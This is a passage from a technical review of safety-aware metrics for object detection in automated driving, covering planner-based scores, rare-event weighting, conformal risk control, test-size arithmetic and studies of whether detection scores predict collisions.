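Li and Yang tested TIP with their company's planner. In one recording, a phantom appeared close in front of a slow vehicle that was already braking gently. The plan hardly changed, and PKL was only 0.8. But the planned braking became much more abrupt, with a jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of −76 m/s³ instead of −0.7 m/s³. The error's TIP score was −115.

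PKL can also overstate an error. In the two-outcome example, suppose the detections raise the probability of driving on from 0.9 to 0.999999. Driving on is the likely choice either way, but the divergence is 1.06, almost as high as for the phantom in the lane. Li and Yang found such cases in nuScenes. The best action was to stay stationary with or without the error, yet changes in the probabilities of very unlikely outcomes dominated PKL.

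Ten drivers compared pairs of scenes with real detection errors, drawn from a set of 258. When the metrics disagreed, the drivers sided with TIP over PKL 61% of the time and over NDS 82% of the time. The margin over PKL is modest, and the study has the limits of any test of opinion.

TIP can also give debatable results. In one test, a vehicle driving at 14 m/s fails to detect a stationary car. With braking limited to 4 m/s², TIP rates a miss at 30 m as worse than one at 20 m, because at 20 m the vehicle would crash even if it detected the car. But braking over those 20 m would still reduce the speed at impact from about 50 km/h to 22 km/h, which could decide whether people survive. A utility function for this purpose has to include crash severity.

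TIP measures a change in the planner's preferences, not what happens when the vehicle acts on them. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Luong, 2026) measures consequences more directly by comparing the chosen action with the action the true objects require. Its loss for a braking controller penalises braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing commands.

The same detector was run at low and high image resolution. Across several datasets and planners, 34% to 62% of the switches to high resolution that affected the loss made it worse. In one nuScenes scene, the sharper image improved recall by revealing a bus that the detector had missed at low resolution. But the program wrongly placed the bus in the vehicle's path, so the vehicle braked hard unnecessarily.

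Research on predicting other road users' movements shows a similar gap. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) finds failures using regret, which compares the vehicle's action with better ones it could have taken. Only 35% of the scenes with the largest prediction errors were also among those identified using regret.

### Probing a planner with hypothetical objects

Researchers can also use a planner to find out where detection matters. Philion and colleagues removed each object from a scene in turn, recomputed PKL, and found that the most important objects were not always the nearest. They then placed a phantom object at each point on a grid and found that the most harmful positions were generally along the vehicle's likely path. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes objects one by one in CARLA and measures how the driving changes, which gives a causal test of each object's relevance.

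*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of probing while the vehicle is driving. A detector first processes a low-resolution image, and the planner chooses an action. The program then tests, for each position on a grid, whether the planner would choose a different action if an object were there. The positions where the action would change form the decision-sensitivity field. The program examines those positions and the detections on which the current action depends at higher resolution, and repeats the process until nothing new needs checking.

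Their main planner is a braking controller with three actions: keep speed, decelerate if avoiding an object requires a deceleration of at least 1 m/s², and brake hard if it requires at least 3.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, stopping before a stationary object d metres ahead requires about 50/d m/s². If the vehicle is keeping its speed, the field therefore reaches about 50 m ahead. If it is already decelerating, only an object within about 14 m would change the action. If it is braking hard, the field is empty because no stronger action exists.

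On three datasets, the method chose the same action as full high-resolution processing in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. The low-resolution detector missed some objects that required braking, and the method found 41% to 75% of them. When the researchers moved the same image sections to random positions, it found 8% to 18%.

They also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA on 155 Bench2Drive routes that involve braking, driving each route three times. A separate program steered, and the braking controller acted on each detector version's output.

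| Detector input | Missed braking episodes per drive | Needless hard braking per drive | Drives with a preventable collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 pixels wide | 0.44 | 4.25 | 1.5% |
| 512 pixels wide | 0.35 | 3.90 | 1.7% |
| 960 pixels wide | 0.33 | 3.97 | 1.1% |
| Probing method | 0.28 | 3.07 | 0.4% |

The probing method led to significantly less needless hard braking than all three alternatives, and this was its clearest gain. The collision figures correspond to about 2 drives out of 465 with the probing method and 5 with the 960-pixel images, too few to show a reliable difference. Pham Cong and colleagues say their results describe "decision quality and controlled braking, not driving safety".

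The method allocates computing power and doesn't score detectors, but its field could serve as a zone for counting misses. Unlike a zone built from reachable sets, the field depends on what the planner would do, not on what other road users could do. If the planner reacts too late, its field would be too short, and misses beyond it would go uncounted.

### Does the score inherit the planner's faults?

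If the planner ignores a dangerous object, no planner-centric metric penalizes the detector for missing it. *LMR* (2023) argues that such metrics are not well established because they are complex to implement and depend on the chosen planner or cost function.

The planner behind PKL has several known faults. Its object layers show where boxes are but not their class, so missing a pedestrian gives the same score as missing a barrier of the same shape in the same place. It isn't given the planned route, so at a junction it may not be able to predict which way the vehicle will turn. Li and Yang found that it sometimes plans to reverse, which makes errors behind the vehicle seem important. It can also fail in extreme situations. Guo and colleagues surrounded the ego vehicle with phantom cars 3 m away, and PKL was 199 for 5 cars but only 179 for 30.

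Results can also depend on the planner. Pham Cong and Luong found that the same change in perception can help one downstream system and harm another. In the probing study, controllers for curved and straight paths needed different parts of the image. When the curved-path controller used the straight-path controller's regions instead of its own, its agreement with high-resolution processing fell by 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points.

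Philion and colleagues reply that their planner only has to be good enough to reflect what matters for driving, and they offer PKL as an alternative to other metrics, not the only one to use. The human study supports this for obvious errors but provides little evidence about rare situations in which the planner itself may fail.

Ivanovic and Pavone address this problem by using a cost function that any planner could minimise. This removes the faults of a particular search method, but the result still depends on which terms the researchers include. As printed, their closeness terms depend only on the nearest road user at any moment, so a second pedestrian just behind the first would not affect them.

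Li and Yang accept that the scores depend on the planner but argue that this is not necessarily a drawback. They recommend testing the planner thoroughly first and comparing only scores that come from the same planner. Their own planner had driven 100,000 miles on city streets, with a human taking over about once every 111 miles. They estimate that PKL's planner was validated on under 200 miles of recorded driving.

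This reply is convincing for a developer who wants to know how a detector affects a particular vehicle, because the planner's faults will affect how that vehicle drives. It is weaker for public rankings, where each team may use a different planner, and for deciding which misses are acceptable. A planner update could make a harmless miss dangerous, so the developer would have to recompute the scores after each one.

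Running several planners would show which results depend on the planner. The developer should investigate a miss that changes the plan under any competent planner, and should still check a miss that affects none of them against a worst-case zone. Even if the planners agreed, that would not prove that a score predicts safe driving. In the CARLA tests by Schreier and colleagues, planner-centric scores predicted driving performance less well than mAP did.

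## How should rare and dangerous situations be counted?

Scores based on braking effort or the planner can weight each error by its consequences, but their totals still depend on which situations the dataset contains. A dataset collected mostly on clear days has few misses in fog, so those misses add little to the total however dangerous each one is. Engineers therefore also have to decide how much each kind of situation should count.

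### Expected harm, scenario by scenario

One answer is to estimate the harm from each scenario and add the results:

expected harm = sum over scenarios of (exposure × chance of a miss × chance that the miss leads to a collision × severity)

A scenario's exposure is the share of encounters with other road users that happen in it. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog and 99% in clear weather, and a detector misses 20% of road users in fog and 1% in clear weather. Suppose also that a miss in fog is ten times as likely to end in a collision as a miss in clear weather, partly because other people cannot see the car coming.

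| Per 10,000 encounters | Clear | Fog | Fog's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| Misses | 99 | 20 | 17% |
| Chance that a miss leads to a collision | 1% | 10% | |
| Expected collisions | 0.99 | 2.00 | 67% |

The average miss rate is 1.19%, close to the rate in clear weather, although two thirds of the expected collisions happen in fog. Halving the miss rate in fog would prevent 10 misses and one expected collision, while halving it in clear weather would prevent about 50 misses but only half an expected collision. If collisions in fog were half as severe because traffic was slower, fog would account for about half of the expected harm.

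Testing the detector alone gives only the miss rates. The chance of a collision also depends on the vehicle's speed, its planner and how soon it detects an object it first missed. Exposure must come from traffic and weather data. Weather records usually count hours, which have to be converted to encounters for the formula. If there is fog 1% of the time but half as many people are on the street during fog, only about 0.5% of encounters happen in fog.

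Rough estimates can still be enough to choose between detectors. Suppose a rival detector misses 10% in fog and 1.2% in clear weather. It has more misses (129 per 10,000 encounters instead of 119) but fewer expected collisions (2.2 instead of 3.0). If the collision chances stay the same, the rival is safer whenever fog makes up more than 0.2% of encounters, so the choice doesn't require the exact share.

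### The worst condition and the worst few per cent

Like any average, an expectation can hide a condition in which the detector is useless. If fog made up 0.01% of encounters, a detector that missed everyone in fog would cause just 0.1 extra collisions per 10,000 encounters. But each person who met the vehicle in fog would face a 10% risk of being hit.

A worst-group score avoids this by reporting the highest miss rate of any condition. In the first example it is 20%, however rare fog is. The result depends on how the evaluator divides the conditions, since dense fog alone would probably have a higher miss rate than all fog together. A small group can also have a high miss rate by chance. If a detector misses 10% of road users in each of ten conditions, and the test has 50 encounters per condition, the highest measured miss rate will be about 17% on average.

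Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst share of cases. Ranked by the miss rate of their condition, the worst 5% of encounters in the first example are the 1% in fog and another 4% in clear weather, so their CVaR is (1 × 20% + 4 × 1%) / 5, or 4.8%. For the worst 1% it is 20%, the same as the worst-group score, and for all encounters it is the ordinary average of 1.19%. CVaR lets an evaluator choose a point between the worst-group score and the average, but it again requires exposure estimates, and somebody must choose the share.

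*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) limits the CVaR of losses from operating grid-scale batteries. Its image experiment instead limits the average share of tumour tissue missed, so it provides no evidence on how well CVaR works for perception.

### How far away is detection still reliable?

Conditions such as rain and darkness shorten the distance at which a vehicle can detect an object. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi et al., 2025; presented at CVPR 2026) measures this distance directly. Its metric, PCD, is the farthest distance at which a detector still meets a chosen standard of reliability.

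For each image, the program takes the detector's most confident box of the right class and multiplies its IoU by its confidence. It fits a smooth curve to these values to find their mean at each distance. A statistical test then divides the distances into segments wherever the spread of the values changes significantly. Assuming a normal distribution, the program calculates the chance that the value at a given distance exceeds a quality threshold:

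PCD = the greatest distance at which P(IoU × confidence > quality threshold) > probability threshold

Suppose the mean quality at 80 m is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that quality exceeds a threshold of 0.5 is then 69%, which passes a probability threshold of 50% but fails one of 90%. To avoid depending on a single pair of thresholds, Jiang and colleagues average PCD over many pairs and call the result aPCD.

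The data come from the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track with towers that produce artificial rain. The 1,231 images show a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 m, on a clear day, a rainy day, and a rainy night with and without streetlights. The paper gives the rain rate as 64 mm per hour, but its supplement gives rates of 20 and 40 mm. Five detectors and five segmentation networks processed the images without being trained on them. The table shows aPCD in metres for detecting the car, with AP (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) in brackets.

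| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 (0.51) | 57.2 (0.37) | 3.8 (0.06) | 4.8 (0.05) |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 (0.55) | 86.6 (0.48) | 29.6 (0.13) | 34.3 (0.24) |
| DyHead | 71.0 (0.53) | 66.0 (0.47) | 21.5 (0.14) | 37.1 (0.23) |
| YOLOX | 73.1 (0.40) | 52.4 (0.32) | 23.8 (0.11) | 32.2 (0.19) |
| GLIP | 60.2 (0.42) | 42.6 (0.29) | 37.3 (0.13) | 34.3 (0.15) |

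The best detector depends on how an evaluator combines the columns. If 97% of driving took place on clear days and 1% in each of the other conditions, Deformable DETR would have the highest weighted average, at 102 m, although it barely detects the car at night. Grounding DINO has the highest average if all conditions are weighted equally, at 61 m, and GLIP has the highest worst-condition result, at 34 m.

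The dummy pedestrian was harder to detect. The best aPCD was 27 m on a clear day and 24 m on a rainy night, and all five segmentation networks scored zero on a rainy night without streetlights. These results may be optimistic because the dummy wore a plastic poncho that made it more visible.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the usual metrics don't reflect differences between conditions, but in their own results AP also falls sharply in rain and at night. By their count, aPCD and the usual metrics agree in 11 of 16 experiments. In one of the others, which tests the car on a rainy night, DyHead has the higher AP, but GLIP has the higher aPCD because its scores are higher and steadier over distance.

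PCD is measured in metres, so it can be compared with a stopping distance. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car at 50 km/h needs about 38 m to stop. Engineers should make this comparison with PCD at a fixed pair of thresholds, because an average over many pairs does not correspond to any particular level of reliability.

The probability threshold determines how PCD treats erratic detectors. At 0.5, the spread has no effect, because a normally distributed value exceeds the detection threshold more than half the time whenever its mean does. Below 0.5, a more erratic detector gets a longer PCD, because larger fluctuations lift more of its values over the detection threshold. Yet Jiang and colleagues suggest probability thresholds of about 0.1 to 0.3 for emergency braking, where early detection matters most. If a detector has an independent 30% chance of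 success in each frame, it will find an object in four given consecutive frames less than 1% of the time, so a tracker that requires four detections in a row may confirm the object too late.

PCD also depends on how a network scales its confidence. Halving every confidence would shorten the distance without changing any box or the AP. Because the program considers only one box per image, phantom detections elsewhere in the image do not affect PCD.

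### Misses in a row

A long run of missed detections is a rare and dangerous event. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The vehicle's tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash, so the dangerous event is a run of 14 misses.

Suppose the detector misses the car in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in 14 given consecutive frames is 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. If instead each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the overall miss rate can still be 10%, but the chance of missing it in all 14 is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or 2.5%.

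How much misses cluster depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), a template for safety arguments about perception, derives an upper limit on the rate of dangerous error sequences from single-frame error rates. It treats errors caused by rain as independent because the drops differ from frame to frame, but errors caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface are not independent because the surface stays the same. Engineers can count runs of consecutive misses directly and report, for each condition, how many objects the detector missed for longer than the vehicle can tolerate.

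### Conformal risk control

A detector's miss rate on test data is only an estimate, and a lucky sample can make it look too good. Conformal risk control sets one adjustable part of a trained detector, such as its confidence threshold or a margin around its boxes, so that the expected miss rate stays below a chosen limit. The method needs n annotated images that the detector did not learn from. For each image, it calculates a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of objects missed. It then picks the least cautious setting for which

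(sum of the losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 represents a complete failure on the next, unseen image. With 99 images and a limit of 10%, the losses can therefore total at most 9. If the next image comes from the same source as the others, its expected loss is at most 10%, whatever the network or the distribution of the data.

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied these methods to railway signals. They collected 3,414 images from videos of 41 French railway lines, taken at least five seconds apart to avoid repeating signals. They adjusted the margin around each predicted box to keep the loss within a 10% limit. One version of the loss was the share of signals that the enlarged boxes did not cover completely, and the other was the average share of a signal's area left uncovered.

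Two of the three pretrained detectors could not meet the limit with a margin of any size, because they output no box at all in too many images. The third, DiffusionDet, met it when its boxes were enlarged to roughly 3.2 times their width and height under the strict loss, or 1.6 times under the lenient one. After additional training, YOLOv5m also met the limit, but only with boxes enlarged about 13-fold, which is too large to locate a signal.

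Another retrained detector had a loss of 12% on the test images. The guarantee allows this because it holds on average over repeated draws of calibration and test images, not for every draw. Andéol and colleagues think conformal methods alone are unlikely to reach sufficiently low risk levels. With n calibration images, the limit cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1) even if the detector misses nothing in them, so a limit of one in a million would require about a million images.

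*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the confidence threshold first, so the number of boxes is no longer fixed in advance. Some of the losses used for this step only check that there are as many boxes as objects. A false box on a tree could then offset a missed pedestrian in the count, so a safety test needs a loss that also matches positions.

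*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) uses such a loss to set thresholds for a camera-based detector, with a 20% limit on the miss rate. On DAWN, a set of real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. The guarantee covers only the average over all images, so good results in other weather can hide a high miss rate in fog. Using a separate threshold for each condition kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in all of them, with 1.6 to 6.2 phantoms per image. On BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 phantoms per image, which would probably make the output useless to a planner.

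Taylor and colleagues therefore propose stating the trade-off directly, as the number of phantoms, λ, that a user would accept to avoid one miss. The program estimates the probability that each box contains a real object and keeps the box if this is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. When each miss was counted as λ phantoms, separate thresholds for each kind of weather had almost no benefit, changing the total error by between −2% and +3%. Whether a detector needs separate thresholds thus depends on whether the developer wants a low total error or a limit in every condition. The study is preliminary, and its probability estimates were poorly calibrated in fog, where 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off contained real objects.

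### How many encounters does a test need?

Suppose a detector misses a proportion p of road users. The chance of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

By the rule of three, showing that a detector misses fewer than one road user in a million takes about three million encounters without a miss. One miss raises the number to 4.7 million, and two raise it to 6.3 million.

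*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on lidar detection, applies this minimum separately to each condition. If fog makes up 1% of encounters, collecting three million encounters in fog would require 300 million in total. A test of 10,000 ordinary encounters would include about 100 in fog, so even if the detector missed nothing, the test could only show that the miss rate in fog is below 3%.

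Showing that a detector fails a requirement is much easier than showing that it meets one. DAWN has only 256 fog images with clean labels, yet in 98% of 200 random splits into calibration and test halves, the detector with a single threshold exceeded the 20% limit on the test fog images.

The formula requires independent encounters, and successive frames of one pedestrian are not independent. A person who stays in view for five seconds appears in 50 frames at ten frames per second. Three million frames would therefore cover only 60,000 people, and zero misses would support a limit of one in 20,000 instead of one in a million. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) reduces this problem by splitting simulated runs into five-second intervals, long enough for its busy scenes to change. But 60 pedestrians on one foggy morning share the same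 fog, street and camera, so counting whole drives or days as units is safer.

Engineers have tried to reduce the amount of testing required by testing parts of the problem separately. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) estimates how often obstacles occur and how often perception fails on them. If there is at most one obstacle per 100 km and the detector misses at most one in 1,000, the vehicle misses at most one obstacle per 100,000 km. Showing this directly would take 300,000 km of driving without a miss. Testing the two rates separately takes 3,000 encounters without a miss for the detector and at least 300 km of driving for the obstacle rate. This saves effort only if engineers can stage realistic encounters or use existing recordings, because encountering 3,000 obstacles on the road at one per 100 km would also take 300,000 km.

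Redundant sensors offer another way to divide the problem. If a camera and a lidar each miss one object in 1,000 independently, both miss the same object only once in a million, and 3,000 encounters would be enough to test each. But suppose their errors have a correlation of just 0.01. The chance that both fail is then

0.001² + 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 times higher. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) concludes that testing would still take billions of frames even under favourable assumptions. The correlations it measured between simple image classifiers were at least ten times too high for redundancy to deliver the hoped-for saving.

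### Testing rare cases on purpose

Importance sampling tests dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic, then gives each one less weight in the result. In the fog example, an engineer could run 5,000 encounters in fog and 5,000 in clear weather instead of 100 in fog and 9,900 in clear weather. Each fog encounter then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each clear-weather encounter has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the collision chances are known, the standard error of the expected number of collisions falls from about 14% to 5% with the same number of encounters.

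The same idea works inside a simulator, where an algorithm can learn which sensor errors or movements of other vehicles lead to failures. This is most useful when each run takes a lot of computing time. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) considers importance sampling or a related method essential for simulations that run the vehicle's actual software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two such algorithms found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random testing found none. Grouping the failures by their patterns of sensor noise then helped trace them to flaws in the perception system.

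To estimate how likely a discovered failure is, the tester must know how much more often the algorithm produced it than real traffic would, and weight it accordingly. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that some statistical inequalities give valid error bounds for such weighted estimates even with a limited number of runs.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into more frequent steps. Suppose one encounter in 100 leads to late detection, one late detection in 100 leads to a gap of less than 2 m, and one such gap in 100 ends in a collision. A collision then happens in one encounter in a million, but each step is common enough to estimate from a few thousand runs that start where the previous step ended.

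These methods cannot correct for situations that the test leaves out. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) points out that importance sampling can fail if the test cases do not cover the real distribution. For example, if no simulated truck ever lies on its side, reweighting the results cannot make up for the missing case. A large number of scenarios does not guarantee variety either. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives an example in which only four of 52 reported scenarios were distinct, and the rest repeated them with changes to objects that did not affect the ego vehicle's driving.

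Wrong exposure estimates distort the result even when the test is sound. If the vehicle from the first example moves to a coast where fog makes up 5% of encounters, its expected collisions rise from 3.0 to about 11 per 10,000 encounters, although the detector is the same. Developers should therefore store the results for each scenario separately so they can recalculate the total when the exposure changes.

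Simulated traffic and images can also be unrealistic. According to *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), rare-event methods often assume simplified traffic models, which can make the simulation less realistic. For images, Taylor and colleagues list DA-Detect, a detector adapted to artificial fog, as raising mAP from 23.4 to 42.3 on street images with fog added by computer. On the real fog photographs in DAWN, however, they measured an AP of 20.4 for DA-Detect and 21.4 for the alternative.

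More simulation cannot remove such an error. If the detector misses 10% of road users in simulated fog but 20% in real fog, a million simulated encounters will only estimate the 10% rate more precisely. In the first example, using the simulated rate would understate the expected collisions by a third. A small real test can reveal the problem, since 200 independent encounters in real fog would produce about 40 misses instead of the 20 expected from simulation.

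## Do safety-aware metrics predict collisions better than average precision?

A detection score can substitute for driving tests only if detectors that score better also crash less. Few designers of safety-aware metrics have checked this. Schreier and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals in 2023 and found none with numbers showing that the new metric matched driving performance more closely than mAP did. They ran the comparison themselves in the CARLA simulator, and average precision did well.

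### Sixteen detectors and one planner

They trained eight designs of lidar detector and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training. They tested each of the 16 resulting detectors in a simulated vehicle on Longest6, a benchmark of 36 routes through six towns, each about 1.5 km long and full of traffic. Every test used the same tracker, controller and planner (a neural network called PlanT). The simulator provided the location of the lane and the state of the traffic lights, so the vehicle needed the detector only for other road users.

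The researchers logged the true and detected boxes during these drives and computed every metric from the logs. They then averaged over the routes and correlated each metric with the number of collisions and with the CARLA driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The table gives the correlations without their signs. The last column adds 95% confidence intervals from Fisher's formula for 16 data points.

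| Metric | Driving score | Collisions | Interval for collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP weighted by inverse distance | below 0.805 | 0.955 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| AP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 | 0.72 to 0.96 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.784 | 0.770 | 0.44 to 0.92 |
| Final displacement of the plan | 0.703 | 0.653 | 0.23 to 0.87 |

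AP here requires an IoU of 0.7, while this version of NDS matches boxes whose centres lie within 1 m. Without its terms for position, size, heading and speed, NDS still correlated at 0.82 with the driving score, slightly above AP's correlation. Schreier and colleagues conclude that matching by centre distance is preferable to matching by overlap.

Inverse-distance weighting is the simplest safety-aware change to AP. An object 5 m away counts ten times as much as one 50 m away. It predicted collisions best, probably because many of them happen when the detector misses someone directly in front. However, its correlation with the driving score fell because, according to the paper, it favours cautious vehicles that complete less of their route.

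The collision count also favours such vehicles, because it isn't adjusted for distance driven. Suppose one vehicle completes all 54 km with 18 collisions, and another gets stuck halfway along every route and has 12. The second has fewer collisions but more per kilometre, with one every 2.25 km instead of one every 3 km.

### How much can 16 detectors show?

The correlation with the driving score is 0.852 for NDS (95% interval 0.62 to 0.95) and 0.805 for AP (0.51 to 0.93). The intervals overlap, but the correlations could still differ significantly because both come from the same 16 detectors. Testing the difference also requires the correlation between NDS and AP, which the paper doesn't report. If that correlation were 0.95, a difference this small would be significant only with about 54 detectors. Testing that many on one graphics card, at three days of driving per detector, would take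 more than five months.

By the same test, distance-weighted AP's lead over ordinary AP in predicting collisions is significant only if the two scores correlate at about 0.96 or more. A correlation that high is plausible because both scores are computed from the same boxes, but nobody has confirmed it.

The 16 detectors also provide less information than 16 unrelated ones would, because each design appears twice. Including half-trained versions widens the range of quality, which tends to raise every correlation. If a developer compared detectors whose AP varied only a quarter as much, with collisions scattered just as widely around the same trend line, the correlation of 0.903 would drop to about 0.47. AP can therefore be useful for rejecting weak detectors but poor for choosing between strong ones.

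Another reason for caution is that the metrics were computed on the same drives in which the collisions happened. If a detector misses a car just before a crash, the miss lowers its AP in the same drive that adds to its collision count. A benchmark such as nuScenes uses recordings of human driving, mostly without incident, so its scores may predict collisions less well.

### Why did the planner-centric scores do worse?

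The planner-centric metrics in this study were displacement errors. They measure the distance between the path planned from the true objects and the path planned from the detections, either averaged over all waypoints or taken at the last one. The study did not test PKL, which compares probabilities, or TIP, which compares the planner's preferences. It is therefore evidence against displacement errors, but it doesn't rule out other planner-centric metrics.

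The result is still surprising, because the planner that produced the scores also drove the car. The paper doesn't explain it, but averaging may be part of the reason. Suppose a drive lasts 6,000 frames, and in 20 of them a missed pedestrian shifts the planned path by 5 m. This adds less than 2 cm to the drive's average displacement, while a harmless shift of 10 cm in every frame adds 10 cm.

Displacement also doesn't measure whether the new plan is worse, which was Li and Yang's objection to PKL. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner, and they note that another planner might depend on other properties of the boxes.

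### A parking test by the designers of USC

NDS-USC has the strongest published figure for a purpose-built safety metric, 0.925. The metric adds to NDS a measure of how fully each predicted box covers the real object as seen from the ego vehicle. Liao and colleagues obtained the figure in the paper that introduced the metric. They connected camera-based detectors to a rule-based emergency brake in Prescan, a commercial driving simulator. In each detector's 100 runs, the vehicle drove itself through a car park while one pedestrian crossed its path.

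| Metric | Correlation with collision rate | 95% interval for 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| NDS | 0.806 | 0.43 to 0.94 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 | 0.75 to 0.98 |

The order supports the metric, but ten of the 12 models were fine-tuned versions of PGD, one of the two baselines. The paper's fine-tuning method includes coverage of the object in the training loss, so the models probably differed most in the quality that USC measures, which would favour USC over mAP. The collision rates are also imprecise. With 100 runs per model, a measured rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

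The scenario also suits the metric. A box that is too near makes the vehicle stop early, which causes no collision in an empty car park but could lead to a rear-end crash on a busy road. The test shows that coverage matters when a vehicle brakes for a single pedestrian, but it can't show how NDS-USC would rank a set of unrelated detectors in traffic.

### Fewer collisions on recordings

Liao and colleagues later tested EC-IoU, their overlap score that gives more weight to an object's near side, in SparseDrive. This end-to-end model detects objects, predicts their motion and plans a path in one network. In their 2026 study, they added EC-IoU to the model's detection loss and left the other losses and settings unchanged. Each row averages ten training runs.

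| Detection loss | NDS | EC-IoU | Collision rate | Distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 52.43 | 42.46 | 0.111% | 0.59 m |
| with EC-IoU, α = 2 | 51.68 | 43.15 | 0.086% | 0.60 m |
| with EC-IoU, α = 4 | 51.46 | 43.25 | 0.078% | 0.60 m |

The collision rate fell by 30% while NDS fell by about one point, so a developer who chose by NDS would have kept the version with the most collisions. This is the clearest published example of a safety-aware score improving while an average score got worse.

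But these collisions are open-loop, meaning that a program checks whether SparseDrive's planned path would hit the road users in nuScenes recordings, and SparseDrive never controls a vehicle. The nuScenes validation scenes contain about 6,000 annotated moments, so the rates correspond to roughly seven colliding plans per training run with the original loss and five with the strongest version. All ten runs use the same scenes, and the paper doesn't report how much the rates varied between runs.

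Open-loop scores on nuScenes can also improve for reasons unrelated to perception. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that a simple network can match the best planners' scores using only the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration. SparseDrive's result would be more convincing if the same change reduced collisions in a simulator where the vehicle carries out its plans.

### From a detection score to collisions per year

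The same 2026 study estimates how many collisions roadside sensors could prevent at a junction. Liao and colleagues start from 1.5 collisions per million vehicles and 20,000 vehicles a day, which gives 10.95 collisions a year. They assume that automated vehicles halve this to 5.48. For the effect of the roadside sensors, they use the formula for the slope of a regression line:

change in collisions = ρ × (σ_collisions / σ_score) × change in score

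Here ρ is the correlation between detection score and collisions, and each σ is a standard deviation. Sharing data from roadside sensors raised mAP with EC-IoU matching by 7.5 points, from 60.94 to 68.44. The researchers set σ_score to 5 points and ρ to −0.8. They took σ_collisions as the square root of 5.48, which is how much a yearly count with that average varies by chance. The result is

−0.8 × (2.34 / 5) × 7.5 = −2.81

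which leaves 2.67 collisions a year.

The value of ρ comes from the parking simulation, which tested other metrics on other detectors, with one pedestrian. Nobody has tested whether mAP computed with EC-IoU matching correlates with collisions.

The standard deviation causes a more basic problem. A regression slope needs the spread of collision rates between detectors, but the calculation uses the random variation from year to year at a single junction. The answer therefore depends on the unit of time:

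| Period | Expected collisions | Collisions prevented, by the formula | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.46 | 0.81 | 178% |
| One year | 5.48 | 2.81 | 51% |
| Ten years | 54.8 | 8.9 | 16% |

If collisions are counted by the month, the formula has the sensors preventing more collisions than happen. The same flaw explains the study's suggestion that cooperative perception could eliminate the remaining collisions if automated vehicles had already reduced them to 1.44 a year. At that average, the formula gives a reduction of 1.44.

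Even with the right standard deviation, the slope would only describe how collision rates differ between the detectors in a test, not how they change when someone improves one detector or adds a sensor to a junction. Some collisions at a junction, such as those in which another driver hits a stationary automated vehicle, may not depend on the automated vehicle's perception. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate depends on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop simulations and long-term field studies.

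### Models that plan directly from sensor data

Some end-to-end models produce no list of objects, so a developer can only score their output. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, while an expert program controlled the speed. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed. The two had a correlation of only 0.39 among the better half of the results.

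For example, two networks had similar average errors, but one made a large steering error in a turn and crashed in every trial, while the other completed most of its trips. As with detection, a brief error at a critical moment had little effect on the average.

Improving the test data raised the correlation more than changing the formula did. Adding drives in which the researchers had disturbed the steering raised it to 0.54, and also using side-facing cameras raised it to 0.77. The added recordings include views from off the ideal path, which a network needs to handle when its own errors take it there. The best alternative formula, which only checks whether the network steers left, right or straight, reached a correlation of 0.65 on the original data.

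Newer benchmarks score a planned path by its consequences instead of its distance from the human one. NAVSIM's composite score is

collision term × road term × (5 × TTC term + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

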